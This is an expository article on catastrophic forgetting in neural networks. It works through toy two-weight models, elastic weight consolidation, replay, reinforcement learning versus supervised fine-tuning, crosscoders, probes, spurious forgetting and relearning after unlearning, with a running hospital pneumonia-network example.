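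Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that learned to reproduce items studied one after another. Further learning did not steadily improve these networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. One likely reason is that a network that has learned to copy many patterns can copy almost any pattern, so a good copy no longer shows that the item was in the training data.

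In a 1999 review of this work, Robert French traced the problem to the single set of weights that all the patterns share. Sharing is what lets a network generalise, because a weight adjusted for one case also improves the answers to similar cases. It also means that an update for a new case changes the answers to old ones. French had earlier reduced forgetting by training hidden layers to use fewer active units for each pattern, so that patterns overlapped less, but networks with such sparse layers tend to generalise less well. (Adaptive resonance theory goes further and assigns unfamiliar patterns to separate units.)

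### Two weights and two tasks

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is y = w1x1 + w2x2, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Both weights start at 0, and training raises them equally because both inputs are 1, so they both end at 0.5.

Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The model outputs 0.5, so training lowers w1 to 0. It leaves w2 unchanged because the second input is zero, which means w2 has no effect on the error.

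| Training | Final weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B mixed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the model had enough capacity for both tasks. Training on B worsened performance on A because nothing in B's example favoured the weights that suit both tasks over the nearest weights that suit B.

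Suppose another model starts from (0, 0) and trains only on the input (0, 1) with target 0.5. Training changes only w2, and the weights also end at (0, 0.5). This model never learned A, but its weights are identical to those of the model that learned A and then half forgot it. In this example, an auditor with only the final weights couldn't tell which model had forgotten part of A, even by testing every possible input.

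The size of the damage depends on the curvature of A's loss. If training on B moves the weights by Δ, A's loss changes by approximately

g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of A's loss before the move and the Hessian H describes its curvature. Training on A had already brought g to zero, so only the curvature term remains. In the example, every entry of H is 1 and Δ is (−0.5, 0), so ΔᵀHΔ is 0.25 and the loss rises by half of that, 0.125. This matches the direct calculation, since A's output is now wrong by 0.5 and half of 0.5² is 0.125.

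Because the formula squares the movement, moving the weights half as far would have raised A's loss by only a quarter as much. The direction matters too. Moving by (−0.5, 0.5) would have solved both tasks without raising A's loss, but moving the same distance along (0.5, 0.5) would have raised it by 0.5. The distance the weights travel is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten. The formula is exact for this model, but in a deep network it holds only for small changes.

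### Partly similar tasks

Forgetting is often worst when two tasks are neither very similar nor completely different. To see why, let B's input have length 1 and lie at an angle θ to A's input, and let B's target be the answer that the shared solution (0, 1) would give. After training on A and then on B, the error in A's output is

sin θ × cos θ

The factor sin θ reflects how much the model still has to learn from B after training on A. When B's input points the same way as A's, the model already gives the right answer and the weights don't move. The factor cos θ reflects how strongly a correction for B changes the output for A. When the inputs are at right angles, the correction has no effect on A. The product is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.5, and falls to 0.17 at 10 and 80 degrees. The example above is the worst case because its inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 0), are 45 degrees apart.

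This result depends on the tasks having compatible targets for similar inputs. If the targets conflict, greater similarity between the inputs makes forgetting worse, as in the experiment with syllables and adjectives. A hospital that stopped sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would produce conflicting data like this, but its doctors would want the network to lose the old pattern.

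### Why shuffling the data helps

Training on A and B together works because A's gradient stops being zero as soon as the weights leave A's solution, so the next step on A corrects some of the damage. Even alternating between the tasks in long blocks helps. If each block runs until its task is solved, A's error after B's block is 0.5 in the first round, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. The original pneumonia network was protected in the same way, because its training kept returning to all the cases.

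Training on tasks in sequence can cause forgetting even when one model could solve them all. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a 2023 result that shows this for classifiers, in a setting where one model could separate the classes of every task. A model trained on shuffled examples from all the tasks still can't answer conflicting tasks perfectly, and a very rare case still has little influence on the average loss.

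Shuffled training also requires all the old data. A hospital may have deleted its old records, and the developer of a large language model may not want to repeat months of training to add one skill. The two best-known remedies replace the full dataset with something smaller.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for the old task. While the network trains on B, it minimises

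L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

Here w*_i is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to that weight. It is the squared slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over A's inputs and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. For a network that fits A well, F_i is close to the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian, so the penalty approximates the curvature term above.

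In the original experiments, a feedforward network learned to recognise MNIST digits in a sequence of tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on earlier tasks as it learned new ones, but the penalty kept that accuracy high. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used the method to train a single network on several Atari games in sequence.

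The two-weight model shows a weakness in this method. Both weights have a Fisher information of 1 for task A, so with λ = 1 the method ends at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is wrong by 0.25 on each task. A larger λ favours A and a smaller one favours B, but no value of λ reaches (0, 1), because the penalty treats the weights separately and does not account for how a rise in w2 could make up for a fall in w1. Using the whole Fisher matrix would solve the problem here, but for most networks that matrix, like the Hessian, is far too large.

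Someone has to save the old weights and compute the Fisher values while A's data are still available, since the final weights contain neither. As a record, the values would show which of the pneumonia network's weights mattered, but not what they mattered for. Because each value is an average over patients, a weight that matters only for one patient in a thousand gets about a thousandth of the protection it would get if it mattered equally for everyone. So the rare and dangerous combinations that a hospital most wants to preserve would get the least protection.

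Synaptic intelligence, another method from 2017, instead estimates each weight's importance during training, from how much the weight contributed to lowering the loss. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* notes that such penalties can be combined with any fine-tuning method.

### Storing or imitating the old data

Replay mixes some old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, replaying the single example from A is enough to reach (0, 1). A hospital that replayed old patient files would also have a partial record, in its archive rather than in the network, of what the network had learned from.

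In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a substitute for old training data that are no longer available. His method feeds random inputs to the old network before the new training begins, records the outputs, and uses these pairs as if they were old examples. How well this works depends heavily on the inputs. If the two-weight model receives (1, 1), it outputs 1, and replaying that pair preserves task A perfectly. If it receives (0, 1), it outputs 0.5. Replaying that pair holds w2 at 0.5, so training on B ends at (0, 0.5), exactly as it would without replay.

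Language models have an advantage in avoiding forgetting because they can generate text that resembles their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained a small transformer on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish alone. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated the forgetting. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but needed far more training steps than this replay method.

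The exception was a model whose first round of training had nearly used up its capacity, so it could absorb new information only by overwriting old information. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes related evidence that longer pretraining makes language models forget more during fine-tuning. Low learning rates partly prevent this, so capacity is probably not the whole explanation.

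Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data are public. Its developers mixed some of those data with new answers from the unmodified Nemotron model, choosing prompts for the abilities they wanted to keep. Replay can also work with data that only approximate the original training data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay cut forgetting more than sevenfold while the model learned the new task just as well. A stronger regularization penalty prevented nearly all the forgetting but slightly reduced new learning.

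Self-generated replay doesn't require stored data, but it still needs the old model to produce the text or the target predictions. It also seems likely to protect common patterns better than rare ones, because the replayed text will contain few examples of subjects the old model rarely writes about.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Most recent work on forgetting concerns language models that developers adapt to a new task after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, often written by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

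Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and kept the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

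To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced the effect in a feedforward network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. They first trained it on pictures of clothing and on pictures of digits, where any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. A 4, for example, could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. In one supervised version, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1, whereas with reinforcement learning any even or odd label that matched the digit still counted as correct.

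The table shows how well various measures of change predicted the forgetting. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of predictions on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The KL divergence here compares the predictions of the original and the fine-tuned network. A network that spreads its predictions over all the even digits already solves the task, so training it to always answer 0 changes its predictions for no benefit. Reinforcement learning tends to avoid such changes because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the correct ones more likely.

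The weak result for Fisher-weighted change raises doubts about elastic weight consolidation, which penalises almost the same quantity. The result may be weak because the curvature formula is inaccurate over the distances that real fine-tuning covers. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

Their most convincing test kept supervised training but changed the labels. They calculated which correct labels would change the network's original predictions least, and trained on those. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from which answers a network learns to give rather than from the training algorithm itself.

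*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point usually made little difference, and switching to a simpler reinforcement learning method also had little effect.

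Training only on answers from the original model still caused a lot of forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated anew at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a Gemma model trained on a Qwen model's answers forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model did. This is probably because the answers were less like Gemma's own.

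Researchers agree less about whether KL divergence is the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that it did not always predict forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied the attention heads that a Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. The model still used about 68 per cent of the original heads after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning had moved its predictions further from the original model's. But they report measuring that distance on older tasks, so the result does not directly test the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues reported. The study also covers only one model, and some of the difference in heads could be noise, since repeated circuit searches often give different results even on an unchanged network.

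A simpler explanation is that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found this difference in every layer and suggests that it lets supervised training overwrite the results of earlier reinforcement learning. However, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the feedforward experiment, which counts against it as a general explanation.

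### How much depends on the settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach cast doubt on the size of the gap. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size of supervised fine-tuning. Each cell below shows the gain on the new task followed by the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points. IFEval is a test of following instructions.

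| Model and new task | Supervised, earlier settings | Supervised, retuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared in all four cases. Reinforcement learning still led to slightly less forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter model and to more learning in two of the four comparisons. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but the model then learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues combined lower rates with smaller batches of 16 or 32 examples instead of 128, which gives the model four to eight times as many updates per pass. This may explain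 the different result.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning could reach high accuracy on chemistry questions only with substantial forgetting, even in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Poor settings are a less obvious explanation for this result, because the group searched a range that included low learning rates and small batches. However, Joshi and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same questions by 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 points elsewhere. The two groups tested older abilities somewhat differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

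Reinforcement learning may still be the safer choice when careful tuning isn't possible. Joshi and colleagues did not test this directly in their main experiments, but they tested self-distillation, which also trains a model on its own answers. Self-distillation gave good results over a wider range of settings than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It also did better on American bar exam questions after both methods were tuned, with a gain of 26.7 points and a loss of 5.4, compared with a gain of 23.3 and a loss of 9.9 for supervised fine-tuning.

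Retuning requires someone to test the old abilities in order to choose settings that preserve them. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would make this testing unnecessary. They tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights moved, but none of these distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. They did not report trying KL divergence on the new task, which needs no old data. Even a reliable KL measure would show only roughly how much a model had forgotten, not which patterns.

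Average scores can also hide losses. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly before and after training may have lost ten answers and gained ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question and corrects for lucky guesses. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, it found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture. Supervised and reinforcement learning had similar enough effects to be analysed together. Most of the models had been released by companies, whose developers had presumably already chosen settings that limited forgetting.

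A hospital could use the same method to build a partial record of what its pneumonia network lost in retraining. It would keep the old network, run the old and new versions on the same patients, and list every case where a correct prediction had become wrong. The list would cover only the patients tested, and a wrong answer would not prove that the old pattern was gone. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required a written response, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Some of what those models seemed to have forgotten may still have been in the weights.

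## Telling what was lost from what can no longer be read out

When a network's accuracy on old cases falls after retraining, the weights may no longer encode the old pattern, or later layers may have stopped using a pattern that is still encoded. If the pattern is still there, a small adjustment can make it usable again, without the relearning that a lost pattern would require.

Accuracy also covers only what somebody tests, so a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on mathematics would miss a change in how it answers harmful requests. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Six then gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often, and the rate rose by an average of about 5 percentage points across all eight.

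### Forgetting of single examples

Networks also forget during ordinary training on one shuffled dataset. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted a forgetting event whenever an image classifier got a training example wrong after getting it right. The study checked each example only when it came up in a minibatch, so the counts are minimums. On MNIST digits, 91.7 per cent of the examples had no forgetting event in any of five runs. The share was 75.3 per cent for digits with rearranged pixels and 31.3 per cent for the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10.

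Separate runs largely agreed on which examples the network forgot most often. Many were unusual pictures, such as a truck against a brown background. Wrong labels had an even stronger effect. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, none of the mislabelled images the network learned stayed learned for the rest of training.

A log of forgetting events would be a partial record of what the network lost, and nobody could reconstruct it from the finished weights. But a high count for a training example doesn't show whether the example is a recording error or a rare, genuine case that a hospital would want its network to retain.

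Compressing a network can also make it forget particular cases. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero to save memory. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

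| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy fell much more in a few classes. Removing 90 per cent changed the most common prediction for about a tenth of the test images. People who examined a sample of these images judged that 59 per cent showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent of other images. They also judged that 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

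### How a feature becomes unreadable

These studies show which examples a network gets wrong, but not what changed inside it. Masip and colleagues describe the internal change in terms of feature directions. Later training can rotate a feature's direction or change the feature's length. Either can reduce the feature's allocated capacity, which measures how little it shares its direction with other features. Capacity falls through overlap when directions move closer together, and through fading when a feature that overlaps with others becomes shorter. A feature can also keep its full capacity but no longer match its readout, the way later layers extract it.

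Two features on two neurons are enough to show the difference. Feature 1 starts in the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 in the direction (0, 1). The old readout of feature 1 is the value of neuron 1. The table shows that readout after various changes when only feature 1 is present, at strength 1.

| Change | Capacity of feature 1 | Old readout | Can a new readout separate the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
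| None | 1 | 1 | Not needed |
| Both directions turn by 90° | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Feature 1 shrinks to half its length | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Feature 1 turns to 60° from feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Feature 1 turns all the way onto feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

The old readout fails completely when both feature directions turn together, although the layer has lost no information. If feature 1's direction instead turns onto feature 2's, the layer gives the same activation for either feature, and later layers cannot separate them.

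Masip and colleagues treat any loss of capacity as damage that later layers cannot repair. This is too strict for a layer with enough neurons for its features. When two features are 60° apart, for example, the readout (−0.58, 1) responds to feature 2 but not to feature 1. The rule does hold in a crowded layer like the pentagon, where five features share two neurons, because no linear readout can respond to one feature without also responding to some of the others.

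Fading reduces a feature's capacity only if the feature overlaps with others. If feature 1 is 60° from feature 2 and halves in length, its capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the capacity of feature 2 rises to 0.94.

### Which features new training disturbs

Masip and colleagues also worked out when these changes happen, using a toy model with known features. The model adds up the feature directions v_i, each multiplied by its strength f_i, and reads the sum with a single list of weights w. If e is the error on a new example, one step of training on the new task changes feature i's direction by

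Δv_i = −η × (average of e × f_i) × w

A feature that never appears in the new data has a strength of zero throughout training, so its direction does not move. Old features are therefore best preserved when the new task uses none of them. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can still make unused features fade.

In the worst case they derive, the old features are active in the new data but count in the opposite direction. In their experiments, with 80 features on 20 neurons and five tasks in sequence, forgetting in this case was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that the old performance is gone. It was highest, at 0.36, when the shared features were active but irrelevant to the new task, because training then puts no pressure on the model to preserve them. It was 0.21 when the shared features had the same role, and close to zero when there were no shared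 features.

Adding layers made the damage much worse for tasks that shared features, and caused some forgetting even for tasks that didn't. A feature in a deep layer depends on every layer before it, so changing any of those layers can alter the feature.

### Following features with a crosscoder

In a trained network the features are unknown, and separate sparse autoencoders for the old and new versions would give two lists that are hard to match. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on several versions of a network at once. It takes each version's activation a_t for the same input, combines them into one sparse list f, and reconstructs every version from that list:

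f = g(W_enc,1 a_1 + … + W_enc,T a_T + b)

a′_t = W_dec,t f + b_t

The function g keeps only a few entries of f active. Column i of W_dec,t is the estimated direction of feature i in version t, so an analyst can compare that column across versions to see whether the feature has changed direction or shrunk.

Masip and colleagues tried this on a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, with a separate output layer for each stage, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. They followed the five most important features from each stage. As training continued, accuracy on earlier stages fell. The overlap between features stayed fairly stable, but the feature vectors became shorter.

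To test whether misaligned readouts had caused the drop in accuracy, they built new classifiers from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy for the first stage but helped the others only marginally, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. The failed repairs are fairly weak evidence for this, because the directions were estimates, and a poor estimate would also produce a poor classifier. In the two earlier layers they examined, features gained capacity instead of losing it.

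The crosscoder also gave some idea of what the features represented. In the first stage, the network had to tell dogs from trucks, and several of the most important features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. Like the asthma pattern, these features may have worked well on the data for reasons that have little to do with the intended task.

Masip and colleagues call the study preliminary. They have not tested how much the results depend on the crosscoder's settings. When all ten classes shared one output layer, overlap increased more and lengths fell less. The method also needs a saved copy of the network from every stage, and in this study it used the training images from all five stages.

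Other researchers have applied crosscoders to language models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares saved copies of a model from different points in pretraining to see when features appear and which ones last. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports that feature directions became shorter as unlearning made a model forget more, which also looks like fading. But crosscoders can miss the features responsible for a model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several types of crosscoder on ten models that had each been fine-tuned to show a narrow, known behaviour. The best existing type found a responsible feature in six of the models, and the paper's own type found one in all ten.

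### Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare circuits across versions of a model, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues did in May 2026 with a Qwen model's attention heads. The 52 per cent overlap they found after supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above chance. The original circuit contained 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model, so a random choice of 265 heads, roughly the size of the new circuit, would include about 46 per cent of the original circuit. The 68 per cent overlap after reinforcement learning is further above the 51 per cent or so expected by chance.

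The reinforcement learning model was trained further from the supervised one, so some of the original heads may have returned to the circuit. In one set of runs, the overlap rose from 69.8 to 72.5 per cent between the first and second passes of reinforcement learning. However, these heads were the ones used for chemistry, the new task, so the comparison doesn't show which heads the model's older abilities had lost.

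### Three tests for a surviving pattern

If a pattern no longer appears in the outputs, an auditor can look for it in the hidden activations, try to repair the readout, or retrain the network on the pattern and see how quickly it returns.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden activations, using labelled examples of the old task, while the network stays fixed. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting as the fall in the probe's accuracy from the old network to the new one. Forgetting measured with a probe is often much lower than forgetting measured at the output. In Masip and colleagues' toy model, tasks that used the same features in the same way produced a forgetting score of 0.21 at the output but nearly zero with a probe. The feature vectors had grown longer, so the old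 readouts no longer decoded them correctly.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that several unlearning methods cut a classifier's accuracy on one class to zero, but that a probe could still identify that class quite well.

But a probe can succeed even if the network never learned the pattern. Hidden activations carry much information about the input, and the probe is trained on labels, so it might detect pregnancy in a network that had never used pregnancy to predict risk. A fair test would also probe a network trained without the pattern. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

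Repairing the readout is a closer test of whether the network's old way of using the pattern still works. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on one set of classes and then another. They used a sparse autoencoder to define "concepts" in the old activations and found that many stopped activating after the second task. Fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones restored many of the concepts and most of the accuracy of a probe trained on the old activations, though usually not all of it.

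By the strictest definition, no concept was completely lost. This is weak evidence that the network retained the concepts, because a concept counted as lost only if its probe made no correct detections. Even a probe that always output "present" would have passed. The linear map is also fitted to old data, so, like a probe, it may extract information that the network no longer uses.

Training methods can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by a network's outputs or by its hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task fell from 93 to 86 per cent with a method that includes replay, and from 72 to 46 per cent with elastic weight consolidation. Yet concepts that had stopped activating were easier to decode after elastic weight consolidation than after the replay method.

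Relearning speed is the oldest of the three tests. Hermann Ebbinghaus used it to study human memory in the 1880s, and *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces its first use on catastrophic forgetting to Hetherington and Seidenberg in 1989. If a network relearns an old pattern faster than it learns a comparable new one, some trace of the old pattern probably remains. A fair comparison is hard to find, since a network may learn faster just because the words or the type of question are familiar.

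Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. To control for familiarity with the names, a comparison model saw both names in separate sentences but never the link. After further training on other facts, the model that had learned the link relearned it in about 0.7 fewer steps than the comparison model took to learn it. A new fact took just under four steps, so the saving was about 18 per cent. Models that had learned a wrong element for Myrorak had no such advantage, which suggests that the saving did not come from practice with the question.

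The effect is small and comes from one model with three random seeds. The model also had not fully forgotten the facts when relearning began, although the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

Without such controls, relearning can be misleading. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), networks retrained from scratch without one of ten classes recognised none of that class's test images. After a relearning procedure, they recognised 12 to 54 per cent, depending on the class. These networks had never been trained on the class, so the improvement could not have come from a surviving memory of it.

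### Spurious forgetting in language models

Language models provide some of the clearest cases of hidden knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps.

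They then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so correct answers had to come from facts the model still held. The copies scored nearly 100 per cent if retraining began within those first 150 steps, and 96 per cent if it began after all the new training. The model had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer the questions. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

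They also cite a safety case in which ten training examples lowered a chat model's safety score from 100 per cent to zero, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how such a collapse can happen. They trained a transformer on two groups of facts whose answers came from separate lists, then on new facts whose answers came only from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

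The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Suppose the right answer to an old question is Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 2, Denver 1 and Oslo 0. Of the three, only Oslo is on the list of cities used in the new facts. If the new training adds 3 to the score of every city on that list, Oslo now scores highest. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting 3 from Oslo's score restores the right answer.

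When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because they applied the same correction to every old fact of a given type, so it could not have supplied the individual answers. The slow decline came from accumulating changes specific to each fact.

They reproduced all three phases in a small feedforward network and found that the recovery depended on normalisation, which rescales the hidden layer to a fixed size. At first, a large common shift helps with the new facts by outweighing the network's wrong individual guesses. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift outweighs those too, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. When the researchers replaced normalisation with ReLU, recall of the old facts collapsed and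 never recovered. An older design like the pneumonia network would therefore probably not recover this way.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, old facts recovered during training on invented people with random details, but not during training on real products, where the kind of product gives a hint about the manufacturer and the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and expect natural recovery to be weaker on real data.

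A common shift could also affect a medical network. If a hospital retrained its network on a year of unusually severe cases, every patient's predicted risk might rise by a similar amount. The network would label many mild cases as dangerous but could still rank patients correctly. Its AUC, which depends only on the ranking, would hardly change, so a fall in accuracy with a steady AUC would be an easily checked sign that the network still held the old patterns.

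### Patterns that return after unlearning

Knowledge that stays hidden in a network is welcome if the network forgot it by accident, but a problem if a developer meant to remove it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied deliberate removal in two-layer networks that learned logical formulas. Each formula had several clauses, such as "inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on", and the output was on if any clause was true. Unlike in most networks, an analyst can read the clauses from the first layer of weights.

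The researchers applied three unlearning methods until the networks no longer detected one chosen clause but still detected the others. Two of the methods edit the existing weights, and both left the weights for the chosen clause almost unchanged. After brief retraining on the full data, the networks always detected the clause again. Even retraining that left the clause out restored detection in 46 per cent of runs with one method and 83 per cent with the other. The weights moved back almost exactly along the line unlearning had moved them.

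The third method trains a new network to imitate the old one on the remaining data. The new network's weights were very different from the original ones, but this proves little because a reordered copy of a network can look just as different. The clause returned only when the new network was retrained on that clause alone, not on the full data, which suggests that it had much less of the clause left.

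Larger models show a similar weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to regain removed content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. Testing a model only right after deletion is therefore not enough if it will be updated later.

### Losses that nobody can list

Kodama and colleagues could check whether a particular clause had survived because they knew the formula. An auditor of an ordinary network has no such list of patterns to check, and all three tests require knowing which pattern to look for. A probe needs labels for the pattern, relearning needs examples of it, and a repaired readout has to be checked on cases where the pattern matters.

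Testing every combination of inputs is no substitute, because even the pneumonia network has far too many. Most combinations would match few or no patients, which is too little data to train a probe or to judge how quickly the network relearned a pattern.

A crosscoder could suggest possible lost patterns without anyone naming them first, but it needs the old network and can miss features. Comparing the two networks' predictions also requires the old network, and it identifies patients whose predictions changed rather than the patterns that were lost. Suppose the old network had scored pregnancy as protective and the new one gives some pregnant patients a higher risk. The network might have lost a pattern about pregnancy or one about fast treatment, or all its scores might have shifted. If the hospital had deleted the old network and nobody had discovered the pregnancy pattern, nobody could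 tell from the new predictions that anything had changed.

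## Networks designed to keep their learning readable

Stephen Grossberg of Boston University argues that developers should replace backpropagation because the networks it produces are unexplainable and prone to forgetting. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2020) repeats a 1988 list of 17 differences between backpropagation and adaptive resonance theory (ART), the alternative he introduced in 1976. He argues that nobody should trust a backpropagation network with medical or financial decisions, because nobody knows what it bases its predictions on. He adds that an unpredictable part of its memory can collapse at any point in training. *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (Grossberg, 2025) extends both criticisms to large language models.

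Like French, Grossberg blames the forgetting on shared weights. He compares remedies such as elastic weight consolidation to epicycles, the extra circles that kept Ptolemy's model of the solar system working.

The warning about sudden collapse is too strong for ordinary training on shuffled data, because most of the dramatic losses described earlier came from training on new data without the old. Some of the 2025 evidence is also out of date, such as the scores below 5 per cent on a mathematics olympiad. Language models reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems within months. Neither point shows whether ART avoids both faults.

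### How fuzzy ARTMAP learns

An ART network sorts inputs into categories and keeps a separate list of weights for each one. It changes a category's weights only if a new input resembles them closely enough. Otherwise, it tries another category or creates a new one. *Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Carpenter, Grossberg and colleagues, 1992) introduced a version that handles graded inputs and links each category to a known outcome. *A Neural Network Architecture for Autonomous Learning, Recognition, and Prediction* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) sets out the steps.

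The network first scales each of the M findings to lie between 0 and 1. It then adds the complement of each one, so a list a becomes

I = (a, 1 − a)

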